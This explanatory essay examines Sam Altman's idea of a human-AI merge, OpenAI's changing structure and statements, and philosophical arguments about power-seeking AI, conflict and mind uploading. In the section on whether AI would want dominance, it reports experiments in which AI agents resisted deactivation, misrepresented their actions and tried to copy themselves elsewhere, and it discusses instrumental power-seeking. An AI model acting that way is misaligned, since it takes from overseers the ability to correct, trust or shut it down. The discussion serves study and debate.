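# Sam Altman's idea of a human-AI merge and OpenAI's conduct

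## Who is Sam Altman, and what do "merge" and "successionism" mean?

Sam Altman is an American entrepreneur and the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In December 2017, when he co-chaired OpenAI with Elon Musk but was not yet its chief executive, he wrote on his blog that a merge of humans and machines is "probably our best-case scenario". He meant, roughly, that people and artificial intelligence (AI) should become one group or one kind of being, because two separate ones would probably come into conflict. Altman is unusual among the many people who have held such views because he went on to run one of the companies building the world's most capable AI systems, and so could in principle act on them.

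Altman grew up in a suburb of St. Louis and dropped out of Stanford University to start Loopt, a location-sharing app, at 19. Loopt was among the first companies funded by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor in very young start-ups. It did not do well, and after seven years another company bought it, mainly for its staff. Altman moved to Y Combinator and was soon running it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he recalled that OpenAI began as one of six research projects there, after a year of dinners about AI, many with Musk. He said it was at first a side interest among the hundreds of ventures he was spending time on, but that he then became "obsessed" with it.

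### How OpenAI is organised

The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and expected its researchers to publish their work and share any patents. Its backers, including Altman, Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, pledged $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Altman later told Stratechery that nobody involved thought they were starting a company. He said they had no product or plan for one, and did not yet appreciate how expensive the computers would get. He added that he would of course have set it up differently if he had known what he knows now.

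In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would now have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form would let it raise the money and still put its mission first (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore created a "capped-profit" arm, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, which was 100 times for the first investors, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only once the investment had generated $1 billion. The cap is very loose by ordinary business standards, and it makes sense only if one expects, as OpenAI did, that success would create far more value than the company could ever owe its investors.

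The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the new arm, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Altman was by now chief executive.

OpenAI replaced this arrangement on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold ordinary stock, which rises in value with the business and is no longer capped. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly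 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's holding at about $130 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive further shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

So the nonprofit gave up its claim on everything above the cap in exchange for a fixed share of the whole company. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much money one expects OpenAI to make. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received nearly all the profits from an enormous success and perhaps nothing from a moderate one.

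On paper the Foundation still controls the company, since it appoints every director of the for-profit and can replace them at any time. An earlier board used its power over the chief executive in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for a few days. In practice the two boards were almost the same people at the time of the restructuring. Altman and six of the other seven Foundation directors were also full members of the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board without a vote. OpenAI committed to moving a second director into the same non-voting role within a year. It reasonably defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", but the overlap means that the people who would have to overrule the company for the sake of the mission are mostly the people already directing it.

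Musk, who had left the board in February 2018, sued OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion over OpenAI's move away from its original form. A jury rejected the claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The next change will probably be an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the general public. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for one with the US securities regulator, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The company was then valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in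 2027* (2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) described a private funding round that would carry OpenAI over in the meantime. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported, without naming a source, that the IPO had been delayed to the first half of 2027. As of early December 2026, OpenAI is still a private company controlled by a nonprofit, with a listing perhaps six months away.

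### The terms

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An example would be a system that handled a firm's bookkeeping, software and legal letters for months without supervision, and did all of them better than the staff it replaced. The definition covers only work, so a system could meet it without being conscious, having a body or thinking like a person. It also matters commercially, because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel has verified (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*).

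OpenAI's leaders do not always use "AGI" so strictly. In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, said one of the company's three main goals was to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". Under the Charter's definition, that would mean giving each person an assistant that is better than they are at most paid jobs.

*Superintelligence* is AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A system that could outdo the best chemists, generals, novelists and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats the world champion does not, because it can do nothing else.

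*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a program pass all its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The programmer did not get what he wanted, even though nobody attacked the system and nothing broke. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI described this danger as machines "pursuing goals misspecified by their operator" and listed it separately from malicious people misusing AI.

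The separation matters because people also use "alignment" for something more demanding. The same announcement described OpenAI's safety staff as working to align AI with "human values", whereas Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, want it "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". An AI that helps a poisoner is aligned with his intent, but not with anyone's idea of human values. Control is also distinct from alignment, because an AI could have exactly the same goals as its makers and they could still be unable to switch it off.

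*Transhumanism* is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. A transhumanist would like a drug that stopped ageing or an implant that gave perfect memory, and would want other people to be free to use them too. The people changed by such technology may be very odd by present standards, but the purpose is to benefit them.

*Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of life. Suppose that in five hundred years no humans are left, and machines cleverer and perhaps happier than any human have spread across the galaxy. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but a successionist would call it acceptable, or even good, much as parents accept that their children will outlive them. Successionists don't necessarily want anybody killed. AI would also have succeeded humanity if humans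 dwindled peacefully, or lived on in comfort with no say in what happens.

*Merge* is Altman's own word, and by far the loosest of these terms. It covers any of the very different ways humans and AI might become one group or one kind of being. A *physical merge* changes or replaces the body or brain. It might use a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it, so that a person could ask an AI a question by thinking it. Or it might use mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. A *behavioural merge* happens through habit and attachment, without changing the body. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening, counts it as a close friend and makes no serious decision without it has partly merged in this sense, using only a phone.

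A merge at the behavioural end is so mild that many people would not call it a merge. At the uploading end it comes close to succession, because if the copy in the computer is not really the person, a machine has taken that person's place. How close Altman's merge comes to succession therefore depends on which kind he means at the time.

### Merging with machines before Altman

The idea of a merge was decades old when Altman took it up. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined its most extreme form, in which a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer while the patient stays awake. In the same book, he looked forward to intelligent robots inheriting the world as humanity's descendants, an early form of successionism.

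Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He thought very close links between people and computers might be one way to create such intelligence. He urged researchers to pay more attention to that route because it seemed to him easier, and possibly safer, than building a superhuman machine from scratch.

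The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the merge and was hopeful about it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected that tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect the brain to computers, and that human and machine intelligence would be thoroughly mixed by 2045.

Musk turned the idea into a business by co-founding the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. He argued that people take in information quickly through their eyes but put it out very slowly through their fingers and mouths, so they would fall behind AI without a faster connection to computers. He and Altman were still co-chairs of OpenAI at the time, and during 2017 both argued publicly for joining humans to machines, though Altman's version was broader and did not depend on surgery.

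### What Altman believes, and what OpenAI did

This raises two questions. The first is what Altman meant by a merge in 2017, and whether he still holds that view. The second is whether his belief changed anything OpenAI did. Even if Altman wants a merge, it does not follow that OpenAI is working towards one.

OpenAI's conduct usually has several explanations, each sufficient on its own. This is true even of its delayed IPO, which has nothing to do with merging. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman gave safety as his reason, calling this "an ill-advised moment to go public" given what was happening with AI. He also defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure" because it lets the company act against its own business interests. But Ma also noted a June report that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay, and that a major consideration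 was the listing of Musk's company SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. EconoTimes added that OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less keen than it had hoped. Altman may well have been sincere, but the delay alone cannot show this, because a company worried about its share price would also have waited.

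Altman has also attributed OpenAI's behaviour to beliefs that don't depend on a merge. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) granted that some of what the company does looks weird, such as buying huge amounts of computing power on a relatively small revenue, and attributed it to "our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". When Stratechery asked for his personal motive in starting OpenAI, he replied that building AGI and making it a net good for the world would be one of the most exciting and positive things anybody could ever do. These are his own accounts, and chief executives have reasons to talk publicly about prosperity rather than brain implants. Still, anyone who thinks the merge was the real motive has to show why the stated ones are not enough.

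Other people also influence what OpenAI does. Altman has one seat on the Foundation's board, Microsoft and the other investors have their own interests, and the staff who build the systems have views too. Altman's view of the merge was at most one of many influences on OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Superalignment team, the group it had set up to align superintelligence.

Altman might also believe in a merge even if OpenAI had never done anything that looked like pursuing one. He might think that it will happen by itself or that another company should build the implants. The word "merge" is also loose. If heavy reliance on software counts as merging, then every popular product from OpenAI or its competitors is evidence for the theory, whatever their chief executives believe. More useful evidence would be choices that someone who wanted a merge would make and that an ordinary AI company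 seeking customers and capital would not.

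## What does the 2017 essay argue, and does the argument hold?

The argument appears in Altman's *The Merge*, a post of a few hundred words that he wrote at the invitation of the publishing site Medium and copied to his own blog. He did not set it out formally, and much of the post is about phones and social media. But there is an argument in it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, people will build AI that is smarter than they are.
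2. Humans want to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond", and superhuman AI will want this too.
3. Only one species can be dominant, and two species that want something only one can have will come into conflict.
4. If humans and AI become one team whose members care about each other, there are no longer two sides to fight.
5. No other outcome avoids the conflict as well.
6. So a merge is probably the best case.

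Altman states most of this outright. He only implies that AI will want dominance, and he never says that the alternatives are worse, although the conclusion does not follow without it. A merge might prevent a fight and still be a worse way of preventing one than something else. The closest he comes is a guess that humanity has two options. It can work out what a successful merge looks like, or it can be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.)

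The rest of the essay is milder. Altman expected the merge to be gradual, and thought this might be why people had stopped talking about "the singularity", which suggests a single moment. He believed the merge had begun a few years earlier, with phones determining what people did, social media feeds how they felt and search engines what they thought. He thought it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

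Altman was also unhappy about the part of the merge that had already happened. He said he had been extremely addicted to the internet. In a footnote he predicted that "attention hacking" would be "the sugar epidemic of this generation", and complained that he was angry and unhappy more often than before. He ended by asking the whole world to take the subject more seriously, because worldwide coordination is slow and "we need it for this", but he did not say what anyone should coordinate on. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, which presents the essay as a plan for human extinction, leaves out the footnote and the appeal, and mentions the chatbot only to dismiss it as not a true merge.

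### The New Yorker profile and the brain-preservation deposit

Altman had been starker a year earlier, in a 2016 New Yorker profile. Truthdig quotes him as saying that any future without a merge would bring conflict, with one side enslaving the other. He said he would love the "full-on-crazy" version of the merge, in which human brains are uploaded into the cloud. He wanted to "level up humans" because their descendants would either conquer the galaxy or extinguish consciousness in the universe forever.

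In 2016, Altman treated conflict as certain without a merge. In the 2017 essay, he called the merge only "probably" the best case and no longer mentioned slavery. Oddly, the 2016 version also included an outcome where humans win, which Altman still counted as a failure. He seems to have regarded human control over AI as a kind of conflict, which would explain why control is not among the options in the 2017 essay.

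MIT Technology Review reported in *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* (2018) that Altman had joined a waiting list at Nectome and was one of 25 people who had paid a $10,000 deposit. The start-up planned to connect terminally ill customers to a heart-lung machine and embalm their brains while they were still alive, under general anaesthetic, in the hope that scientists would one day scan and simulate them. Altman said he was pretty sure that minds would be digitised in his lifetime, and added, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

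Torres (2026) says in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that Altman "signed up" with Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. This is too strong, because Nectome had nothing to sell yet and anyone on the list could get the deposit back on request. Altman may also have been partly supporting one of his own start-ups. He was president of Y Combinator, which had put $120,000 into Nectome, as it did into every company it accepted. Within weeks of the report, MIT's Media Lab ended a subcontract with Nectome (Korosec, 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*). The deposit is decent evidence that Altman took uploading seriously in 2018, but it does little to show that he had arranged to be uploaded.

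### Can anyone stop superhuman AI?

Altman expects superhuman AI because he thinks any scientific advance eventually happens if the laws of physics allow it. The forecast has held up well, but his argument is a rather weak reason to think that nobody can stop AI, because "eventually" could mean five years or five hundred. A ban that held for a century would be consistent with Altman's rule and would matter a great deal to everyone alive today. His own plea for worldwide coordination also makes sense only if people can still change something, such as when superhuman AI arrives or who builds it.

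Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which is sympathetic to the merge, offers a better reason. Strict limits on AI would require governments to watch and coerce people to an unprecedented degree. But this is an argument that the drawbacks of stopping AI would be too great, not that stopping it is impossible. One would then have to weigh them against the drawbacks of merging, which in some versions include brain surgery for several billion people.

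### Would AI want to be dominant?

Altman relies on comparing AI to a species and never explains why it would want to be the dominant one. Wolves compete for territory because evolution favoured wolves that did, but companies train AI systems, mostly to do what customers ask. A system could be brilliant at chemistry and have no interest in which species is dominant.

A better argument is the one philosophers call *instrumental convergence*. Some things are useful whatever one ultimately wants. A robot can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. Money, computing power and influence are useful in the same way. AI might therefore seek power purely as a means to a harmless goal.

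Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined how far this holds. He modelled an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and always takes the branch with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Since nobody knows what a future AI will want, he assigned values to the outcomes at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or excluding any set of preferences. A goal is convergent, roughly, if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney showed that power is convergent on several definitions, though to different degrees.

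This predicts less than it seems to. Suppose an agent must choose between owning a factory and owning a library. Nobody can say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants to do, and Tarsney proved that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. The ranking becomes clearer for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since owning everything includes owning both. Altman's premise is therefore more plausible for a vastly superhuman AI than for a modest one, and unfortunately he was writing about the vastly superhuman kind.

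Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For AI to disempower humanity, it would have to want power so much, or care about people so little, that it accepted permanent catastrophe to get it. Thorstad thinks the known examples of AI learning the wrong goal are far less extreme than this. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it collected keys and ignored the chests. He also told the model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and when he asked if it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, it refused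 on sensible moral grounds.

The GPT-4o example is not very reassuring. It shows that the model could give the right answer, but a deceptive system could give it too. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, cites experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves onto other machines. These were adversarial tests, and Chin attributes the behaviour to systems with tools and some awareness of their situation pursuing their goals, rather than to any survival instinct. Resisting shutdown is much less extreme than wanting to rule the planet, but it is a convergent goal and has appeared in real systems.

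So Altman overstates his case if he means that superhuman AI must want dominance. It would be safer to say that nobody can yet rule this out. That weaker claim is probably all he needs, since even a modest chance of losing a conflict with AI would be worth a lot of effort to avoid. AI might also attack humans without wanting dominance. Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that it could come to see humans as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them for that reason.

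### Would the two sides have to fight?

Two parties that want the same thing may still not fight over it, because war destroys part of what they want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies to AI a bargaining model that political scientists use for wars between states. Suppose humans and AIs dispute resources worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. But if both sides believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 60 by fighting, and no split of 100 can give both sides that much.

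Goldstein thinks that humans and AIs would be unusually prone to this kind of mistake because AI capabilities are hard to measure. They would also struggle to keep a deal. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year has good reason to renegotiate this year's deal, and humans who foresee this have a reason to strike first. Human enemies also usually limit a war by respecting things that both sides have, such as borders, cities and civilians, but AIs may have none of these.

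This supports Altman's worry about conflict, but Goldstein's remedies differ from a merge. He suggests measuring AI better, capping the growth of its capabilities, and perhaps giving AIs territory or a vote. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose legal rights for AI because they think existing law makes violent conflict more likely. Goldstein also suggests designing AI to be more like humans, which Altman does not consider. This would bring the two sides closer without changing anyone's brain.

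The bargaining model applies only to AI of roughly human power, which is a serious limit. Goldstein accepts that it doesn't cover cases like humans stepping on anthills. One reader replied to *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the version of the paper he posted online, that people cannot negotiate with a hurricane or an asteroid either. Altman suggested that AI might think the differences between humans and bonobos "barely worth discussing". If so, bargaining will fail, but it is also hard to see why such an AI would want to merge with humans, since humans have never shown much interest in merging with bonobos. The merge would have to happen before the gap became so large, or the AI's builders would have to make it want one.

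### Would a merge remove the conflict?

Altman describes a team in which "all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Suppose everyone on Earth became close friends with a chatbot. People would then care about the chatbot, but this wouldn't remove the danger that AI would want something incompatible with what humans want. If the AI does care about people, they are already safe without the friendship, and if it doesn't, the friendship makes them easier to manipulate. Preventing the conflict therefore depends on getting AI to care about people, which is an alignment problem.

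Altman's description of the merge so far should have worried him more. He describes algorithms that tell people what to do and that he had "a very hard time resisting", which involves little teamwork between people and AI. Friendships with AI have since become widespread. Torres cites a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI for companionship. It is hard to see how these friendships have made powerful AI safer.

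Even if a physical merge turned humans and AI into one kind of being, it would not necessarily prevent conflict, since humans are already one kind of being and have fought each other throughout history. Merged people might also fight each other, or dominate anyone who could not afford the technology or did not want it. Altman's purposes also require mutual concern, which electrodes do not provide.

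Another objection is that brain interfaces may not make people a match for AI, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Implants carry risks such as infection and bleeding, which a paralysed patient might accept but a healthy person probably would not, especially when a desktop computer provides most of the same benefits. Even if an implant could move enough data in and out of the skull, the brain would still have to make sense of it, so one would have to upgrade nearly the whole brain. But a machine that could do the work of nearly a whole brain would already be a human-level AI, and it would run just as well outside the skull. On this view, a full merge would become possible only after people had already built the AI they hoped to merge with in time.

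In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) thought it best to enhance human biology first, so that more competent people could oversee the arrival of superintelligent machines. But he expected enhancement to bring the machines sooner, because smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science. He did not think enhancement would let humans keep up with the machines, since the physical limits on machine thought are far higher than those on any brain.

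Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of the book, replied that his dismissal of interfaces "may be too hasty", because implants will not always be as crude and risky as they are today. This is fair, but it deals only with the medical objection. Even safe implants would be awkward to replace. As the researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, people can get a new phone at a shop but would have to go to hospital for a new implant. The AI in people's heads would therefore tend to be older than the AI in data centres.

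A better reply is that the merge might only need to keep people involved during the most dangerous years, rather than level with AI forever. Chess offers some support for this, because for a while a competent player working with a program could beat stronger programs playing alone. The programs then improved until the human had little to add, so the example is encouraging only if the dangerous period is short.

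A merge also leaves open who would be in charge. Suppose an AI did 99% of a merged person's thinking. The human part might still direct it, perhaps as a minister directs a large and capable department with plans of its own. But ministers sometimes approve whatever their department proposes. The human part would stay in control only if the AI part did what the human part wanted, which is the alignment problem again. Otherwise the conflict between human and AI would continue inside one person.

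A defender of the merge might say that this draws the boundary of the person in the wrong place. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) discusses an Alzheimer's patient who relies on a device to remember things. She has become dependent on the device if it is separate from her, but if it is part of her mind, it has arguably made her more autonomous. By the same reasoning, the decisions of an AI that was part of someone's mind would be that person's own. This is persuasive for a memory aid, but less so for a system that has goals or that a company can alter overnight. *The Future of the Mind* (Schneider, 2019) raises a related worry, that AI companies should not be the ones to decide what human minds become.

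### Would the person survive?

Uploading avoids the problem of the slow brain by doing away with the brain, but the philosopher Susan Schneider objects that the person may not survive either. In an extract that Nautilus published from her book *Artificial You* (2019), she illustrates this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan he is dismayed to find himself still lying in the machine, and still ill. The android has his memories and personality and will take over his possessions, while he lives out his days in a colony on the moon.

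If memories and personality are what make someone Jake, then the original and the android are both Jake. But they are in different places, leading different lives, and a single person can't do that. So the android must be somebody else who resembles Jake, much like an identical twin. Destroying the original during the scan would leave only the android, but it would not turn the android into Jake.

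The usual reply comes from Kurzweil, who pointed out that the body replaces its molecules all the time. He compared a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which persists although the water constantly changes. On this view, a computer that preserved a person's pattern would preserve the person. Schneider grants that the pattern may be essential, but says Jake's case shows it is not enough. Perhaps a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Ordinary people do this as their molecules change, but Jake's android does not.

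Kurzweil's side can improve on this by making the change gradual. Turner and Schneider imagine a product, also called Merge, that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years, so no second Jake suddenly appears. Whether the customer survives now depends on what a person is. If people are their brains, the customer dies at some point during the transfer. If they are souls, the customer survives only if the soul stays. If they are made up of memories and character, the customer may survive if the enhancements do not change these too drastically. If there is no such thing as a self, there was no one to survive or die in the first place.

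Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and an experiment would not settle it, because even a copy would sincerely insist it was the original. Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility" and want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose the dispute, as drug companies must disclose medical risks. Schneider calls herself a transhumanist in Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* and says she found the idea enthralling as a student, so the recommendation does not come from hostility to technology.

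Another reply is that survival in the strict sense does not matter. Nectome's co-founder Robert McIntyre told MIT Technology Review that a simulation was "close enough that it's worth something". The philosopher Derek Parfit had defended a more careful version of this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that what matters is the continuation of one's memories and character, whether or not the result is strictly the same person. Someone who agrees with Parfit can upload without worrying about strict survival, but many people disagree with him.

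Nectome's version is about the worst for anyone with these doubts, because the customer dies first and the scan may come much later. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who believes in uploading, told MIT Technology Review that mapping a whole human brain might be possible in a hundred years. Bostrom added a practical problem in his 2014 article. He thought crude uploads, which would be distorted, vaguely human minds, would come before faithful ones, and that even before the crude ones, what researchers had learned about the brain would probably help somebody build a brain-like AI.

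Altman uses the word "merge" for both ends of this range, which is a problem for his argument. Friendship with a chatbot does not threaten anyone's identity, but it does nothing about the conflict. Uploading might help with the conflict, but it could end the people he wanted to save. He is talking about phones and feeds when he says the merge has already begun, but his claim that it is the best case requires something much closer to an upload.

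### Control, delay and what follows from each belief

Even a successful merge would be the best case only if no alternative were better. The most obvious alternative is very capable AI that remains under human control. Altman's omission of this option is strange, since he co-chaired OpenAI, which already employed people to work on it. The 2016 interview suggests that he thought of control as slavery. This would be a serious objection if AI had desires of its own that humans were frustrating. But if developers could make an AI that wanted to help people, it is not clear that controlling it would be slavery.

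Most kinds of merge need an AI part that shares or obeys the wishes of the human part, so a merge might be a good thing to do with aligned AI, but it is not a substitute for aligning it. One could also defend the omission by saying that control is fragile, and that any arrangement in which humans command a much cleverer AI will sooner or later break down. That may well be true, but most kinds of merge would then break down in the same way.

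The essay also omits three other options: not building superhuman AI, building it much later, or building it only up to some limit. Goldstein's cap on capabilities is one example of such a limit, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people. Altman had excluded all three options in 2017 by saying that the process "probably cannot be stopped". His case for a merge as the best outcome therefore depends heavily on a single sentence about scientific progress.

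Someone could believe that nobody can stop AI without believing that merging with it is best, or the reverse. A person who thought AI unstoppable but disliked the idea of merging would work on alignment, or on treaties to govern AI once it existed, while someone who wanted a merge but thought AI could be stopped would delay AI until the brain interfaces were ready, because a merge after superintelligence may come too late. Altman held both beliefs, which gave him a reason to speed up work on the interfaces and, as far as he could, to slow AI down.

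Neither a belief in the merge nor a belief that AI is unstoppable is a reason to build AI faster. That requires a further belief, such as that a careful company should get there before a careless one, or that the benefits are too great to postpone. So if OpenAI releases models quickly, a belief in the merge does little to explain it. Spending money and effort on connecting brains to computers would be better evidence of a belief in the merge, since a belief that AI is unstoppable gives nobody a reason to do that.

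## How did Altman's statements on superintelligence change from 2015 to 2026?

In *Machine Intelligence* (2015), a two-part blog post published months before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He first wrote about merging the same year, two years before *The Merge*, as the last item in a list of proposals for regulating AI.

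In 2015 Altman thought the machine could wipe people out without being hostile, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. It might simply not care about people and need something they were using. He expected that somebody would eventually tell a program to survive and reproduce. Even if nobody did, survival would be a useful step towards most other goals, which is the instrumental convergence argument. Altman's 2017 claim about dominance needed this argument, but he left it out of that essay.

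His remedy was regulation by the US and every other government. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review their code. The first superhuman system would have to avoid harming humanity, detect other such systems, and otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman also wanted generous funding for safety research and a long-term plan for living alongside such machines. He thought "the most optimistic version" was some kind of merge, but said nobody had to work the plan out yet.

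The future he hoped for included people uploading themselves and living forever in computers, or machines that were in some way descendants of humanity. But he did not think a good outcome was the default, and he was not very optimistic about his own safeguards because he thought humans would always be the weak link. Still, a machine that is not allowed to affect the world is about as controlled as a machine can be. Human control was central to what he wrote in 2015 but is missing from his statements of 2016 and 2017.

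Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario", meaning Dario Amodei. Amodei later worked at OpenAI, left to co-found its rival Anthropic, and by November 2026 was publicly arguing with Altman about human control.

### From existential risk to a gentle singularity

In May 2023, Altman, by then running the company behind ChatGPT, signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They thought that within ten years AI might exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They raised the possibility of existential risk and promised a much richer and more creative world if things went well, but did not mention merging.

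They made three proposals. First, the leading developers should coordinate, perhaps through a joint project set up by governments or by agreeing to limit the yearly growth in AI capability. Second, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency should inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or compute (the processing power used to train and run AI), and should be able to restrict what the project released. Smaller models would be exempt. Third, researchers had to find out how to make a superintelligence safe, which nobody knew how to do.

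*Governance of superintelligence* also gave reasons for thinking that nobody could stop AI, which *The Merge* had not done. The benefits were huge, the cost was falling every year, and more groups were building it. Stopping them would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. Altman had concluded from this premise in 2017 that people should merge with AI, but in 2023 he and his colleagues concluded from it that AI needed inspections and safety research, which seems to me more natural.

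Altman already sounded more alarmed on some occasions than on others. At a US Senate hearing that month, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs but, when pressed, said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

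*The Intelligence Age*, which Altman posted on his personal site in September 2024, mentions neither extinction nor a merge. He predicted that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (three thousand days is a little over eight years). He also predicted that everyone would eventually have a personal team of AI experts, and that humanity would fix the climate, settle space and discover all of physics. The risks he named were disruption to jobs and a shortage of chips and energy, which could lead countries to fight wars over AI and limit its use mainly to the rich. His remedy for the shortage was to build more data centres, which OpenAI wanted. He argued that people are more capable than their ancestors because of the society around them, not because their genes have changed. On that view, technology can greatly enhance people without altering their bodies.

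Altman returned to the merge in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 post on the same site. He wrote that the takeoff had started but would feel manageable to live through, because the singularity happens bit by bit and "the merge happens slowly". He imagined a breakthrough in materials one year leading to fast brain-computer interfaces the next. Some people would then choose to "plug in", while many others would live much as before.

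This merge is far more modest than the one Altman described in 2017. He now presented it as something that would happen to those who wanted it, and did not claim that it would prevent a conflict between humans and AI. A merge that most people stayed out of would be unlikely to prevent one. His plan for safety was to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any person, company or country. In 2017 he had counted social media feeds as an early part of the merge, but in 2025 he gave them as an example of misaligned AI, because they keep people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. He had disliked the feeds in 2017 too, but had not yet concluded that alignment had to come before merging.

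OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) followed in November. It is weaker evidence of what Altman thinks, since only the company signed it. OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and said the whole field might need to slow down as AI approached recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. It also wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. But it wanted almost no new regulation for AI as capable as the systems of the time, and it especially opposed different rules in each of the fifty states. It wanted access to AI to become as basic a utility as electricity or clean water, and AI to help people achieve their own goals. The document did not mention merging.

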